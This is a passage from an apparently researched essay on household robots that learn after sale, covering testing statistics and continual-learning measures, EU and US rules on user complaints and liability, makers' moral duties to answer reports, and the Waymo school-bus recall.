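Even a perfect score in the 120-trial tests of fleet learning would therefore have been compatible with a true failure rate of one in 40. Showing that a fault occurs less than once in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 500 hours for one robot that makes an attempt every minute. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. The trials must also resemble real use, because 30,000 passes around one bowl in one test room reveal little about how the robot would handle a glass bowl on a rug. Strictly speaking, the count also starts again whenever the policy changes.

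When a fix follows one user's report, it helps to consider the repair separately from its side effects. The old software hit the dog's bowl so often that twenty test passes without a collision would be good evidence that the fix worked, though the new software could still hit the bowl on several per cent of passes.

Side effects are much harder to rule out. Suppose the retrained vision software causes a new kind of accident once in 10,000 runs, and each robot does 30 runs a month. A trial release to 20 homes has a 94% chance of getting through its first month without such an accident. In 1,000 homes, the maker should expect about three a month. The maker can tell the woman that her robot no longer hits the bowl in tests, but it can't tell her that the update is harmless.

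This is a good reason to begin with the smallest change that works. A no-go circle around the bowl affects one robot, and engineers can check it in an afternoon. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes changes that a robot can handle by updating its context from those that require retraining. The maker could add the circle first and retrain later, in an update that addresses many reports at once. Testing one large update takes less work than testing twenty small ones, but if the large one causes a new fault, engineers will have more trouble finding which part caused it.

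### Measuring a robot that keeps changing

A test of one version can't show how well a robot copes over several years. Nguyen and colleagues propose four measures for this. For example, suppose a robot completes 90% of its chores until the family rearranges the living room. It updates once a week, and over the next four weeks it completes 60%, 70%, 80% and 88%. The maker counts it as recovered once it is within 5% of its old level, or at least 85.5%, so it recovers in the fourth week. Meanwhile, its three older skills have dropped by 0, 6 and 3 points from their best scores, and one of its last 20 versions broke a protected safety limit.

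| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation rate | 1 divided by the number of update steps needed to recover | 1/3 |
| Forgetting rate | Average drop in old skills from their best past scores | 3 points |
| Transient cost | Sum of the shortfalls until recovery: 30 + 20 + 10 + 2 | 62 points |
| Safety-regression rate | Share of versions outside the permitted limits | 5% |

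The transient cost is especially useful because it distinguishes a robot that is slightly clumsy for a month from one that is useless for a month. The forgetting rate is easier to misread. It compares each skill with its best past score, so a lucky result in an old test later looks like forgetting. It also averages over skills, so if a robot with twenty skills completely lost the ability to stop for a child and kept the other nineteen, its forgetting rate would be at most 5 points. A maker should publish the results for safety-critical skills separately.

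Nguyen and colleagues found no benchmark that tests whether a humanoid improves from its own experience after release while its surroundings and body change. They consider this the most important gap in the field, though they think most components for such a benchmark already exist.

Several related tests have appeared since their September 2026 survey, but none seems to fill the gap. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can learn from simple household tasks and then do harder ones. Practice on two simple tasks raised success rates on the harder ones from 3–12% to 16–52%, depending on the agent and how it learned. Further practice brought no consistent gain. However, the agents choose each action from a list and have no body that could wear out. He and colleagues use a humanoid, but it learns from recorded human motion, not from its own working life.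 *HUMANO* (2026) covers 100 humanoid tasks and focuses on skills and how well they carry over to new situations. *Learning to Live* follows a real robot's experience, but only for one robot over one day.

### Telling owners, and letting them refuse

In its guidelines, Microsoft advises designers of AI systems to limit disruptive changes, tell users when the system's capabilities change, and let them give feedback during normal use. This advice matters more for a robot than for an app, where a rearranged menu slows users by a few seconds. People who live with a robot learn where its arm will swing and stand somewhere else, so a new path could injure someone even if it is better in every test.

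A useful notice would therefore describe the robot's behaviour. An owner who reads "It now takes a wider path around objects in the dark" knows where not to stand, which they couldn't learn from "performance improvements". The notice also has to reach people who never open the app. The robot could announce the change aloud and move more slowly for the first few days.

Researchers seem to have published little on how owners react when a familiar robot changes overnight. The nearest evidence is that the people who taught a robot arm by pushing it did not find it more predictable, even though they had caused the changes themselves. An owner whose robot changes overnight knows even less about what changed, so she may well trust it less for a while. A maker could test this by comparing owners' corrections and daily use in the same homes before and after an update.

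Owners can have good reasons to refuse an update. The current version may suit the household well, and the maker's tests can't rule out a rare fault in the next. A person with dementia may depend on the robot doing everything in the same order. But refusing an update can also put people at risk who had no part in the decision. For example, if the owner refuses an update that stops the robot from driving into crawling babies, a visitor's baby could be hurt.

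Testing also gets harder when owners can refuse updates. If they could accept or reject each of five updates separately, the maker would have up to 32 combinations to check. Letting them stay on an older complete version is easier, because five updates then produce only six versions. The maker could support each version for a fixed period and let owners who dislike a new one go back within a month.

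Compulsory updates are easiest to justify when they fix dangerous faults, so makers should release safety fixes separately from new features and changes of style. An owner shouldn't have to accept a faster walk to get a fix that makes the robot stop for children. Even a safety fix doesn't always have to be compulsory. If the fault affects only how the robot grips baby bottles, the owner could keep the old version with bottle handling switched off.

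## What does the law require when users report a problem?

A maker that receives a complaint can investigate it, repair the robot, warn other owners, pay compensation or do nothing. How much choice it has depends mainly on whether the complaint concerns safety. Suppose three owners of the same model of household robot complain to its maker. The first says that the robot pinched his finger, the second that it has become too slow for her, and the third that it no longer does what he bought it for. This section starts with European Union law because the EU has written rules for machines that learn, several of which take effect between December 2026 and August 2028.

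### A duty to investigate that mostly misses robots

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the General Product Safety Regulation, contains the clearest duty to deal with complaints. Article 9(11) requires manufacturers of consumer products to provide a public channel for complaints, such as a phone number or a section of their website, and to consider the needs of people with disabilities. Under Article 9(12), they must investigate complaints that a product is dangerous and keep an internal register of these complaints, recalls and corrective measures. They may keep personal data in the register only for as long as necessary for the investigation, and for no more than five years.

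These duties probably don't apply to a household robot. Article 2 exempts products from all of Article 9 if they already have specific safety requirements under EU *harmonisation legislation*, the laws that set common conditions for selling a type of product throughout the EU. One of these laws is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation. It defines machinery broadly, as a set of parts joined for a specific application, with a drive system and at least one moving part. A robot with motorised arms fits that definition.

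The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, but it doesn't define "household appliance". A robot vacuum cleaner probably is one, while a humanoid that carries laundry is harder to classify. The classification makes no difference for Article 9, because those two directives are also harmonisation legislation.

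The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) list furniture among the products to which the general regulation applies in full. A company that sells bookcases must therefore investigate a complaint that one toppled over. Oddly, the maker of a walking robot has no equally explicit duty to investigate a complaint that the robot fell over.

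Parts of the General Product Safety Regulation still apply to the robot. Under Article 20, the maker must notify the authorities without undue delay when its product causes an accident that kills someone or has serious adverse effects on their health and safety, even temporary ones. Importers and shops that learn of such an accident must tell the maker, so the maker should hear about accidents that users report to a shop. The basic requirement to sell only safe products also covers any risk that the more specific law leaves out. Anyone assessing a product's safety must consider its learning functions where relevant.

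The European Commission's guidelines interpret "safety" broadly to include risks to mental health, and they mention anxiety and poor sleep. A complaint that the robot's night-time tidying keeps someone awake may therefore concern safety, although for machinery the specific rules on noise would apply first.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires after a sale

The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Two identical robots may come under different rules, because the date each unit first went on the EU market determines which rules apply.

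The Machinery Regulation is much weaker on complaints than the general one. Under Article 10(4), manufacturers must keep a register of complaints only "if necessary", and must test samples of machines already on the market only when they consider it appropriate given the risks. The article doesn't oblige them to investigate a particular complaint. They must put contact details on the machine where possible, including a website, e-mail address or other digital contact. A visitor without an account could therefore find out where to write, but the article doesn't require the channel to be accessible to people with disabilities.

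Article 10(9) is stricter and requires a manufacturer with "reason to believe" that a machine breaks the regulation to immediately correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. If the machine also presents a risk to people's health or safety, the manufacturer must immediately inform the authorities of every member state where it sold the machine. The same applies, "where appropriate", to risks to domestic animals and property, so a robot that repeatedly hits a dog could trigger the duty even if it never touches a person.

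A user's report can give the maker the "reason to believe" that the regulation refers to. The regulation doesn't set a minimum number of reports, and their content probably matters more than their number. One video of the robot's hand closing on a child's finger might be enough, while fifty messages calling the robot clumsy might not. The wording creates an awkward incentive, because a maker that keeps no register of complaints and reads few of them will have less reason to believe there is a problem. An authority could argue that a strong machine in homes with children plainly needed a register, but it might have to make that argument after an accident.

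### Learned behaviour

Under the safety requirements in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer must assess a machine's risks before selling it, including foreseeable hazards that arise from "an intended evolution" of its "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". For example, if a robot learns its walking speed from its owner, the manufacturer can foresee that some owners will teach it to hurry, and must consider what a hurrying robot does near a toddler. This requirement does not cover changes that nobody intended or could foresee, such as several harmless corrections combining to make a robot routinely cut across the top of the stairs. The general rule that errors in the control system must not lead to hazardous situations would still apply.

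The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour or include any of the three criteria Nguyen and colleagues set for it. A robot that only remembers "basket on the table" might count, because the regulation's word "partially" is broad. A robot with a frozen policy that its maker retrains centrally might not, because the robot does not change itself. On that reading, the special rules for self-evolving machines would not cover fleet learning, although it can change a robot's behaviour far more than a remembered setting does.

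One rule in section 1.2.1 avoids this problem because it applies to every control system. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor the people operating it may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. The robot can still adapt to its owner's preferences within those limits. If the assessment shows that the robot can stop safely for a crawling baby at speeds up to 0.5 m/s, the owner may teach it to drive at 0.2 or 0.4 m/s, but it must not learn to drive at 0.6 m/s near the baby, however often she corrects it.

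Section 1.2.1 adds requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour:

- They must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space".
- If software performs their safety functions, they must record data on its safety-related decisions, and these data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible "at all times" to correct them in order to maintain their inherent safety.

The first requirement suits a factory arm that welds one seam. The maker of a general household robot could define its task as housework, which would exclude very little. If the maker listed the permitted chores instead, the robot couldn't learn to handle baby bottles until the maker added that chore to the list. The last requirement doesn't specify who makes the correction or how. A remote update or a rollback could satisfy it while the maker is in business and the robot is online. Keeping correction possible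 "at all times" is harder if the company fails or the owner disconnects the robot to protect her privacy.

The Machinery Regulation should also make it easier to tell which software was running when something went wrong. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* points out that a machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to its software, including authorised ones. A log must show which versions of the safety software were uploaded after sale, and must cover the five years after each upload. But this log and the data on safety decisions are only for showing the authorities, on request, that the machine complies, and the regulation gives the owner no right to see them.

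### When does a changed robot get a new manufacturer?

A third party can turn a robot into a machine that its maker never assessed, so the Machinery Regulation gives anyone who makes a *substantial modification* the manufacturer's duties for that machine, including assessing whether it conforms. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also make further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that involve altering the machine's safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

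Suppose a start-up sells software that doubles the speed of a robot's arm, and the faster arm is safe only with a new sensor connected to its emergency stop. If the start-up installs the software, it legally becomes the robot's manufacturer. An owner who made the same change to her own robot at home would not, because Article 18 exempts non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use. A technician she paid to do it apparently would, because the exemption covers only users who make the change themselves. The General Product Safety Regulation also exempts changes that someone else makes on a consumer's behalf for the consumer's own use.

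A manufacturer's own updates will rarely meet this definition, because the manufacturer usually planned them. It stays responsible for the machine and must keep its declaration of conformity up to date. The definition fits learned behaviour poorly, because if a robot's own learning raises a risk that nobody foresaw, it is hard to identify a person who "carried out" the modification. The ban on hazardous learned settings works better here, because it applies regardless of who or what caused the change.

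### Machinery leaves the AI Act's main rules

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Some robots would have come under both these requirements and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's first annex, where the high-risk requirements apply directly, to Section B, where hardly any of them do.

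The European Commission must now add requirements matching the AI Act's to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products start on the same day, so moving the requirements for machinery into a separate law adds no further delay on paper. The regulation that made this move also postponed the AI Act's requirements for products by a year.

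Article 72 of the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lives. The Digital Omnibus requires the new machinery rules to reflect this article, along with those on quality management, logs and the reporting of serious incidents. For users who report problems, the most important question is how much of Article 72 the Commission carries over into the machinery rules. If it carries the article over thoroughly, some robot makers will have to look for problems systematically instead of waiting until they have reason to believe one exists.

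Only some household robots would come under these rules. The AI Act treats a product's AI as high-risk only if the AI is a safety component or is itself the product, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. A clear example would be a learned vision system that stops the robot's arm when it detects a person's hand.

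It is less clear whether the high-risk rules cover the policy that folds shirts. Under the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, which explain its purpose, AI intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience does not perform a safety function. But the definition of a safety component also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, and the failure of a policy that moves a strong arm could do that. Still, a maker could keep the policy outside the high-risk rules if conventional electronics limit the arm's force and the law does not require an outside body to assess the robot. Limiting force this way may also be good engineering, since a simple force limiter is easier to test than a neural network.

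Makers stand to gain from the change. A company that uses AI for a safety function should no longer need separate assessments under the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, according to EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. Legislators said the change was needed to simplify the rules and avoid overlaps. EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise makers' obligations without eliminating them, and warns that the effect will depend on rules the Commission has yet to write. Any benefit to consumers also depends on those rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German body for occupational safety and standardisation, notes that the machinery amendment came at short notice and "long remained contentious".

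Both organisations deal mainly with workplaces. Households have more reason for concern, because they have no safety officer to check a robot and no works council to complain to. If the Commission's monitoring rules turn out weaker than the AI Act's, home users will depend even more on the maker's willingness to read their reports.

### Who pays for the injury?

The man with the pinched finger would rely on the European Union's new Product Liability Directive for compensation, since safety rules don't provide it. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date changed from 9 December by a correction in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

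An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider how the product's ability to keep learning after sale has affected it.

The directive also makes manufacturers liable for some defects that arise after a product goes on the market. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist at that point. This defence would be easy to use for a robot that changes every month, but Article 11(2) removes it when the defect comes from software, an update, a substantial modification, or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that the cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can send updates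 has this control.

Suppose a robot is safe when its maker sells it in January 2027, but by March wear makes its gripper close too hard. An owner reports a pinched finger. The maker could prevent more injuries with an update that lowers the grip force, but doesn't send one, and in June another of its robots breaks a child's finger. The maker can't defend itself by proving that the robot was safe when sold. It may have to pay compensation for the injury, even though the directive doesn't require it to send the update.

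This pressure applies only to safety. A product is not defective merely because a better version or update exists, so a maker doesn't become liable by keeping a useful improvement for its newest model. Under the directive, people can claim compensation for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to their other property, such as a water bowl the robot breaks, and for the loss of data that they don't use professionally. They can't claim for damage to the robot itself, such as the loss of its ability to load the dishwasher.

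The law makes it easier for someone who can't inspect a neural network to prove a defect. Courts can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker doesn't. Courts must also presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The ban on hazardous learned settings is such a rule. If a robot learned from its owner to swing its arm dangerously fast and hit a guest, the guest could use the breach of that ban to establish a defect. The maker may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

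The best evidence could still be lost before an injured person sues. The Product Liability Directive gives them three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was liable. But the Machinery Regulation only requires data on a self-evolving robot's safety decisions to be kept for one year. It also reserves those data for the authorities, and it is unclear whether a court could order a maker to give them to an injured person. Anyone hurt by a robot would be wise to write to the maker within days, asking it to preserve the robot's logs.

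A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. For an owner, that might include refusing a safety update after a clear warning. If a visitor's baby is injured because the owner refused the update, the maker still owes the child the same compensation, because a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce the maker's liability.

### When the report concerns security

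A user's report may suggest that someone has hacked the robot, for example if she hears a stranger's voice from it or notices its camera following her when it should be idle. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with software and a data connection, has required manufacturers to notify the authorities when they learn that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Similar duties apply to severe security incidents, with the final report due within a month of the fuller notification.

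From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also provide a contact address for reporting vulnerabilities, have a policy for handling such reports, and fix vulnerabilities without delay. They must normally support a product in this way for at least five years, or for its expected time in use if that is shorter. Security updates must generally be free.

These duties are more specific than anything in the Machinery Regulation about ordinary faults. A researcher who reports that strangers could take over the robot's arm can expect the maker to have a procedure for handling her report, but a user who reports that the arm swings too close to his head when nobody has hacked it has no equivalent guarantee, although he may be in more danger.

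### How the United States differs

In the United States, a household robot would normally come under the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Federal law requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the agency immediately when they obtain information that reasonably supports certain conclusions, including that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The agency interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, but normally allows a company that is unsure whether it has to report up to ten working days to investigate.

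This duty can begin before anyone is hurt, much like the duty in Article 10(9) of the Machinery Regulation. The American statute has no equivalent of the EU's rule on learned settings and relies more on companies' reports once a product is in use. Owners can also report harm on the agency's public website. The European Commission says consumers in the EU can submit complaints about dangerous products through the Safety Gate Portal.

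Road vehicles come under another agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. A vehicle maker must notify it within five working days of determining that a safety defect exists. Larger car makers also send it quarterly figures, including the number of consumer complaints and warranty claims, so the agency can look for patterns before a maker recognises them. These rules don't cover household robots, so nobody outside the company automatically sees how many people have complained about one. Extending the quarterly reports to home robots would be a modest reform, though a fall in complaints could also mean that dissatisfied owners had stopped using their robots.

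### The three reports

Sales law also matters for reports unrelated to safety. Two EU directives from 2019, one on the sale of goods and the other on digital content and services, give consumers remedies when goods don't conform to the contract. The claim is against the seller, which may be a shop rather than the maker. For goods with software in them, the seller must ensure that the buyer gets the updates needed to keep them in conformity, for as long as a consumer can reasonably expect.

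The table shows how EU law would treat the three reports, assuming each owner bought a new robot after all the rules except those due in 2028 had taken effect.

| Report | Must the maker correct the robot under the Machinery Regulation? | Must it notify an accident? | Does product liability apply? | Is there a claim against the seller? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It pinched my finger" | Yes, if it has reason to believe that the robot breaks a safety requirement | Only if the injury is serious | Yes, if a defect caused the injury | Possibly |
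| "It has become too slow for me" | No | No | No | Only if the robot is slower than the contract or reasonable expectations allow |
| "It no longer does what I bought it for" | Only if the lost ability affects safety | No | No | Often |

The pinched finger can create the most duties for the maker, depending on how bad the injury was and what caused it. If the robot broke the finger, the maker would almost certainly have to notify the authorities in the country where it happened. A red mark that fades in an hour is unlikely to count as a serious effect, but the maker should still find out why the hand closed. If the cause is a fault in the sensor that should detect fingers, the maker has reason to believe that every robot with that sensor is dangerous, and must correct them all and inform the authorities wherever it sold them. If the man had wedged his hand into a joint to retrieve a coin,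 the maker's duties depend on whether it should have foreseen this, because the robot must also be safe under reasonably foreseeable misuse.

If the maker recalls a robot, the owner can claim a remedy without proving that the robot is dangerous. The European Commission notes that this right has no time limit. The remedy may be a repair, which owners may do themselves if they can do it easily and safely, so a free software update could sometimes be enough.

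The slow robot triggers no safety duty. If its owner has simply grown impatient, no one has broken a contract either, and any reason for the maker to help her is moral or commercial. She may have a claim for lack of conformity if the robot itself has changed, for example if the seller advertised that it clears a table in five minutes and an update has made it take fifteen. But if the maker slowed the arm because the old speed was dangerous, it can't restore that speed just for her, and her remedy might have to be a lower price or a refund.

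The third report could mean many things, so the maker has to ask what the robot has stopped doing. If an update has left it unable to load the dishwasher, the owner probably has a good claim against the seller. If it fails because he has moved into a house with a narrow kitchen, he probably doesn't, unless the seller promised that it would work there. A customer who pays by the month for a robot he doesn't own has to rely mainly on his contract and on national law, because the directive on goods covers sales.

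The same sentence could also come from someone who bought the robot to carry hot drinks near his grandchildren and finds that it no longer stops when they run in front of it. His complaint sounds like one about performance, but it gives the maker reason to believe that the robot is unsafe. A maker that sends its safety team only the reports that mention an injury would miss it.

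## Do robot makers owe users more than the law requires?

An owner whose robot has become too slow for her has no legal claim if it still works as the seller promised. If the maker owes her anything more, it is for moral reasons.

One possible reason concerns a robot's purpose. In his book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell criticises the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and judge it by how well it achieves it. In his alternative, quoted in Interconnects, people judge a machine by whether its actions are likely to achieve the outcomes they themselves want. Nobody can write those outcomes down completely, so Russell wants machines to stay uncertain about them and keep learning from people.

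A robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to ask before acting. Suppose it finds papers spread over the kitchen table. It estimates an 80% chance that its owner wants them cleared away, which would be worth 2 points to her, and a 20% chance that she laid them out on purpose, in which case clearing them would be worth −4 points. Clearing the table at once is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points on average. Asking first, and clearing only if she says yes, is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points. Asking is therefore better unless her annoyance at the question outweighs the 0.8-point gain. A robot that was certain she wanted the table cleared would expect no benefit from asking, or from stopping when she objected.

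The same reasoning applies to the people who build the robot. In his Interconnects essay, Nathan Lambert advises designers to assume that their settings are always imperfect and that a model of one person won't fit another. A maker that freezes a policy and then ignores the robot's owners treats its guesses on release day as certain. But Russell's argument concerns what makes a machine good for people and doesn't settle who must pay to make it better. A chair that hurts its owner's back is a poor chair, but few people would say that the carpenter owes her another.

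An owner can put a cushion on the chair, but she can't retrain her robot's policy, and she may not even be able to read its logs. She depends on the maker for any change beyond the settings. Owners accept this when they buy the robot, but the woman who bought hers in January couldn't have known then about the knee or the baby.

Makers also create expectations by asking for feedback. An owner who answers questions, describes faults and lets engineers see her living room is doing unpaid work on the product, and she can reasonably expect somebody to read what she sends. If this were the only reason for the duty, a maker could avoid it by never asking. But the duty also rests on the owner's dependence on the maker, which is even greater when she has no way to report a fault.

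### Showing what feedback changes

An owner can't tell whether the maker has used her feedback unless the maker says so. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that records what an automated system is optimising, which feedback it takes and what its designers have changed as a result. The designers would update the document for as long as the system is in use.

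Developers already publish *model cards*, short descriptions of a trained model and its known limits. Gilbert and colleagues argue that issuing a new card with each version wouldn't be enough, because harm can build up over a series of updates. A card also doesn't record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it and what evidence would prove them wrong. People may also use the same app for years without noticing that the model behind it has changed.

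The objective matters because the same knowledge can produce different behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, two navigation systems with identical models of traffic recommend different routes because one minimises travel time and the other fuel use. Feedback matters because a system can influence the data it later learns from. Gilbert and colleagues cite predictive policing, where police send more patrols to districts with more recorded arrests and so make more arrests there. A robot maker that repairs only what owners complain about could create a similar loop, in which its robots improve most for owners who find it easy to complain.

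For a household robot, part of such a report might look like this:

| Entry | Hypothetical content |
|---|---|
| Objective | Finish chores, with points deducted for the time taken |
| Feedback used | Owners' ratings and operators' interventions |
| Feedback not used | Comments from visitors |
| Assumption | Owners want chores done quickly |
| Evidence against it | More than 5% of owners lower the speed |
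| Latest change | After 212 complaints about noise, no deduction for time at night |

The owner of the slow robot could learn from such a report that her robot had slowed down because other people wanted quiet. She might still object, but she would know the reason for the change. But because the maker writes the report, outsiders would need some access to the robot's tests to check it. Gilbert and colleagues worked through examples for a chatbot, a game-playing program, film recommendations and traffic control, so the idea remains untried on household robots.

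*Contestable design* aims to give owners power over what a robot does, which they don't get from reading a report about it. A system is contestable if the people it affects can challenge what it did and someone with the power to change the system has to reconsider. EU data protection law already gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions, such as a computer's refusal of a loan. Nobody could review the thousands of movements a robot makes in a night, but an owner could contest the rule behind them, for example that speed doesn't matter after dark. A form that only adds complaints to a training set wouldn't make the robot contestable, because no person has to respond to them.

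### The case against

A maker that tries to satisfy one user may wrong another. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes how Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, tried to make its cars more "confidently assertive". They now drive around a stopped delivery truck even if that means crossing the double line. A passenger who is late for work will probably like this, but an oncoming cyclist may not. Lambert considers it nearly impossible to weigh objectives that affect several people, because there is no common scale for comparing them. Similarly, a change that one household wants in its robot can make things worse for other households with the same model.

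Some requests are dangerous and should be refused however often the owner repeats them, such as a request for the robot to move faster around her baby. Even a harmless change has drawbacks for people who liked the old behaviour and have learned where the arm will swing.

Support also costs money. Suppose each owner sends one report a month, and each report takes half an hour of staff time at $60 an hour. That is $30 per robot per month, or about 6% of the $499 monthly rent for 1X's humanoid NEO. For a $799 robot sold outright, the cost of reading reports would exceed the purchase price in 27 months. The company would have to charge more, and people who wanted a cheap robot without support could no longer buy one. The expense might also keep a start-up from ever launching its robot, though a large manufacturer might absorb it.

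These practical objections rest on a principle that makers owe buyers only what they paid for. A dishwasher's manufacturer doesn't owe a buyer a new programme if she later takes up pottery. Likewise, if a company advertises a robot honestly, warns that its abilities may not suit the buyer later and sets the price accordingly, the buyer has received what she agreed to buy. Dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere, which already gives the maker a reason to listen to them. On this view, a moral duty to keep adapting the product would give some buyers more than they paid for at other customers' expense.

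These arguments are strong against a duty to do what users ask, but much weaker against a duty to answer them. A maker can answer everybody even when their wishes conflict, because a refusal with reasons is still an answer. Competition doesn't help an owner who has already spent $20,000 on a robot, or a visitor who never chose it. Cost remains a serious objection, so the effort a maker puts into answering should depend on what is at stake.

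### A duty to answer

Such a duty could have five steps: acknowledge the report, investigate it, decide what to do, explain the decision, and change the robot if the reason is good enough. The effort required might vary from report to report, as three examples show.

| Step | "It's too slow for me" | "It hits the dog's bowl at night" | "It drove at my child" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Automatic reply | Reply from a person within days | Phone call the same day |
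| Investigate | Check whether an update changed the speed | Find the log and reproduce the collision | Do the same at once, and stop the robot from driving meanwhile |
| Decide | Product team, with similar requests | Engineer | Safety team |
| Explain | Reason for the speed, and any setting she can try | Cause, and the version with the repair | Cause, and what other owners need to know |
| Change | Only within speeds the maker has tested | Yes, unless the repair does more harm | Yes, or remove the function |

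Whether a reason is good enough depends on how serious the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they can avoid it themselves. A change that puts others at risk needs a much stronger reason than an optional setting does. If the maker refuses, the owner should be able to ask somebody outside the original team to review the decision.

Sorting reports also cuts the cost. If nine in ten reports take two minutes each and the tenth takes two hours, the average is about 14 minutes, or $14 per report instead of $30. That is still a lot for a $799 robot, so its maker might reasonably answer routine complaints in groups.

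The duty is easiest to fulfil when helping one customer helps everybody. The Infinite Loop's *What robot makers learn from the people using their machines* (2026) gives an example from Dusty Robotics, whose FieldPrinter robot prints building plans on the floors of construction sites. The engineers had scattered rubble around their office and worn hard hats and gloves to test the robot. During a trial, a customer from the drywall contractor Level 5 asked, "What about all the stuff along the wall?" The printer sat in the middle of the robot, so it couldn't reach the edges of a room. Dusty moved the printers to the robot's sides and added a front section that extends towards walls and pipes.

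The customer could see from the new machine that Dusty had acted on the remark. Level 5 was so pleased with the trial, which was initially free, that it later sent Dusty a cheque. This account, published by the cloud-computing firm Nebius, comes largely from Dusty itself and leaves out how long the redesign took. The case shows that a passing remark can reveal a fault that careful testing missed. But Dusty had a commercial reason to fix the fault regardless of any moral duty, because a robot that prints up to the wall is worth more to every contractor.

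The same article describes a cheaper way to serve different customers. Chef Robotics, which makes robot arms that portion food, can change the utensil at the end of an arm while keeping most of the system the same. The maker of a household robot could similarly offer a choice of grippers, so that one owner's request wouldn't change anyone else's robot.

### Waymo and the school buses

The duty is harder to fulfil when the person reporting the problem isn't a customer. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, found that Waymo's driverless cars were passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. In its recall filing to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, Waymo attributed the problem to a software release in August (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses. The release changed how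 they predicted what other road users would do, and a car that had stopped for a school bus then sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A car slows to 5 mph and passes a bus. Waymo's monitoring detects it, and Waymo later identifies it as the first known case |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
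| 5 November | Waymo begins installing the fix, and writes to the school district |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing it |
| 20 November | The district demands that Waymo stop driving during school transport hours |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a review of whether the fix worked |

Waymo took 38 days from the first known case to approve a fix and 56 to install it everywhere. Waymo says its engineers found the cause while analysing a rise in such events, so the company didn't rely on complaints alone. Outside reports still mattered, because media coverage prompted the federal investigation (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The school district had its own evidence because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School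 Buses*, 2026), but few people who complain about a robot can show its maker a video of each mistake.

Waymo replied to the district but seems to have promised too much. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district's letter of 20 November, listed 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November, in which, according to the district, Waymo assured it that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates weren't working. However, Waymo had only begun installing the fix on 5 November, so some or all of the five cars may not have had it yet. If Waymo had told the district that installation would take until 17 November, the district could have warned its drivers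 and judged the fix fairly.

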